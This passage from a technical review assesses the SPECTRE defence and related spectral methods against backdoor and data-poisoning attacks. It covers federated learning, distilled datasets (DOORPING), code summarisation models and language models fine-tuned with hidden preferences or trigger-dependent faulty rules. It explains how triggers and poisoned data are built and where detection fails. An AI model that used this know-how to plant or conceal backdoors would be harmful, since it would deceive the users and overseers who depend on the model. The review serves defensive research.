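SPECTRE's contribution is clearest when there are many malicious clients. When 45% of clients were malicious on EMNIST, early stopping alone gave a poor trade-off between accuracy and security, while adding R-SPECTRE brought it fairly close to the full method. The backbone becomes more important when the data change. In one test, Wang and colleagues removed 90% of the images of digits two to five partway through training. Shadow learning still had 99.7% accuracy and a 1.0% attack success rate. Retraining from scratch with R-SPECTRE every 400 rounds did clearly worse, and using the shadow model for every prediction failed because that model had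 too few examples of the rarer digits.

Shadow learning also handles an unknown target label more cautiously than the original SPECTRE. For each label, it compares the average QUE scores of suspected and unsuspected clients, then keeps the most suspicious fifth of the labels (two out of ten). With 30% malicious clients, the kept labels always included the true target if the defender could rule out at least one label, but sometimes missed it otherwise.

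The filter has more trouble when clients' data differ. EMNIST's original division gives each client a different mix of digits. With 15% malicious clients, the attack succeeded 3.1% of the time when clients sent their average representation for the target label, but 57.2% of the time when they sent one average over all their images. The overall average mostly reflects the client's mix of digits, and this hides the effect of the trigger. Sending a separate representation for each image with the target label reduced the success rate to 1.1% but revealed more about the clients' data.

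The defense also weakens as honest clients have fewer images of the target class. In the most extreme test, poisoned images made up 64% of the examples with the target label, and the attack succeeded 74.6% of the time. Stopping the shadow model earlier reduced the success rate to 33.8% but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who trained the model to make poisoned representations resemble clean ones. On EMNIST digits, the attack never succeeded more than 7.0% of the time. This is encouraging, but digits are easy to classify, and the test didn't include Adap-Blend or Adap-Patch, the hidden attacks that defeated SPECTRE on ResNet-20. The server in these experiments also generally knew the true share of malicious clients, an advantage SPECTRE has had in most tests on images.

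### DOORPING and distilled datasets

Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images. For CIFAR-10, one method replaces 50,000 images with 100, and a network trained on those reaches 64.6% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the full dataset. A company might buy the small set from a distillation service to save storage and computing time, but a malicious service could plant a backdoor in it.

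*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack of this type called DOORPING, which repeatedly adjusts a small trigger during distillation so that the trigger's effect survives the compression. In tests on four datasets with two networks and two distillation methods, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time in 14 of the 16 combinations.

For this test, they changed SPECTRE to run only on the target class, so it did not have to search for that class. They mixed equal numbers of poisoned and clean distilled images in the class, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. In the table, the DD method optimises the synthetic images so that a network trained on them does well on the original data. The DC method makes the synthetic images produce gradients similar to those of the original data.

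| Dataset | AlexNet, DD | AlexNet, DC | ConvNet, DD | ConvNet, DC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 60% | 60% | 90% | 50% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| STL10 (photographs) | 20% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 70% | 80% |

SPECTRE separated the two groups perfectly for SVHN with DD, but the overall average was only 61%. For DC it was 55%, close to guessing. Liu and colleagues conclude that SPECTRE is not a reliable defence against DOORPING, which seems right.

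The individual figures are very uncertain. The distilled sets had ten images per class and every accuracy is a multiple of 10%, so each test probably involved only ten or twenty images. The 20% for STL10 might be due to chance, or the poisoned images might have had lower scores than the clean ones.

The conditions also violate SPECTRE's assumptions. Ten or twenty points are far too few to estimate a covariance in more than a few dimensions, and with half of them poisoned, the robust estimator lacks the clean majority it needs. A real victim would probably be worse off, because every image in the target class would come from the same malicious distillation, and even perfect detection would leave that class empty. The results are therefore weak evidence of how SPECTRE performs on ordinary training sets.

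The PCA defence did no better, giving the poisoned images a lower average score than the clean ones in 11 of the 16 combinations. Those 11 included both SVHN tests in which SPECTRE was perfect, so SPECTRE's extra steps can help even with very few images.

### Spectral signatures in code models

Research on code models has mostly used the PCA defence. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested that defence in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (which also appeared as *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*). There appears to be no published test of SPECTRE itself on code models.

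The models in this study read a Python function and write a short description of it. The attacker adds a trigger to some training functions and gives them all the same description, saying that the function loads safely from disk. The trigger can be a fixed piece of code that does nothing, a random variation on such code, or a set of variable names adapted to each function. Without a defence, all three triggers worked every time, even when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the data.

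Descriptions are not drawn from a fixed set of labels, so the defence ranks all the examples together and removes a set percentage. Previous studies usually scored examples along the top ten principal directions and removed 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples. Le and colleagues compared this with 28 settings for each of nine attacks, varying the number of directions, the removal percentage and the model that supplied the representations. At a poison rate of 1%, the usual setting stopped all three attacks. The table shows the attack success rate after retraining at the higher poison rates.

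| Trigger | 5% poison, usual setting | 5% poison, best setting | 10% poison, usual setting | 10% poison, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 98.3% | 28.1% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Random variation | 100% | 4.3% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adapted names | 0% | 0% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues report that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine cases, and that the best setting reduced the attack's success rate by an average of 41.7 percentage points in those six. The success rate fell in only five of these. In the sixth, apparently the adapted names at 1%, both settings stopped the attack completely.

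The best number of directions depended on the amount of poison. At 1% poison, the attack succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the defence used one to three directions, but only 10.8% when it used ten or more. This fits the pattern in images, where SPECTRE also needed more dimensions for a small attack. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did better by 6.4 and 1.5 points, but both differences were well within the margins of error.

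SPECTRE might need less adjustment on code, because whitening and the QUE score are meant to bring out low-ranking directions, but this remains untested.

Le and colleagues found the best setting by retraining with each option and measuring how often the attack still worked, which a defender also couldn't do. They propose a measure that takes less computation, the share of the remaining examples that are clean. It predicted the attack's success rate much better than the detection rate did, with a rank correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.31. Calculating it requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so researchers can use it to compare defences, but a defender can't use it to choose a setting.

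A small test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model, with 1% of the training data poisoned. Raising the number of directions from ten to 50 halved the attack's success rate for two triggers, to 12.5% and 50%, but the fixed trigger still worked every time.

Poison without an explicit trigger is even harder to find. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports that the best F1 score for spectral signatures was 0.34, reached when 20% of the data was poisoned. A score of 1 would mean that the method found all the poison and flagged nothing else. On unpoisoned data, the method flagged about a tenth of the examples.

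### Language models

At least one paper has directly tested SPECTRE on text for training large language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned fine-tuning data that gives a model a hidden preference, such as a favourable view of a country. They tried 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data, including SPECTRE, the PCA defence and activation clustering, and none reliably stopped the attack.

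This was a difficult test for SPECTRE. Its representations came from a separate, general-purpose text model that had not trained on the poisoned data, so there was no reason to expect it to amplify the backdoor signal. The study's datasets also consisted entirely of poisoned examples unless stated otherwise. If that was true here, SPECTRE had no clean examples to estimate a covariance from, and no ranking could have separated clean examples from poisoned ones.

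*GradSentry* (2026) argues that methods based on comparing examples in a shared space depend on having enough data, especially when one group is much smaller than the other. It describes a filter for fine-tuning data that scores each example separately, using the gradient the example produces in the model's output layer.

The QUE score has done better with a language model's activations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They then used a version of the score to detect prompts that triggered the faulty rule. On average, it ranked such a prompt above a normal one 93.6% of the time for Mistral 7B and 79.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would give 50%.

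Their version whitens the activations with the covariance of trusted examples, so it tests the score without the robust estimator. It also looks for unusual behaviour in a finished model instead of poison in the training data. The results varied widely between tasks, and on Llama many of the detectors they tried performed close to chance on tasks other than arithmetic.
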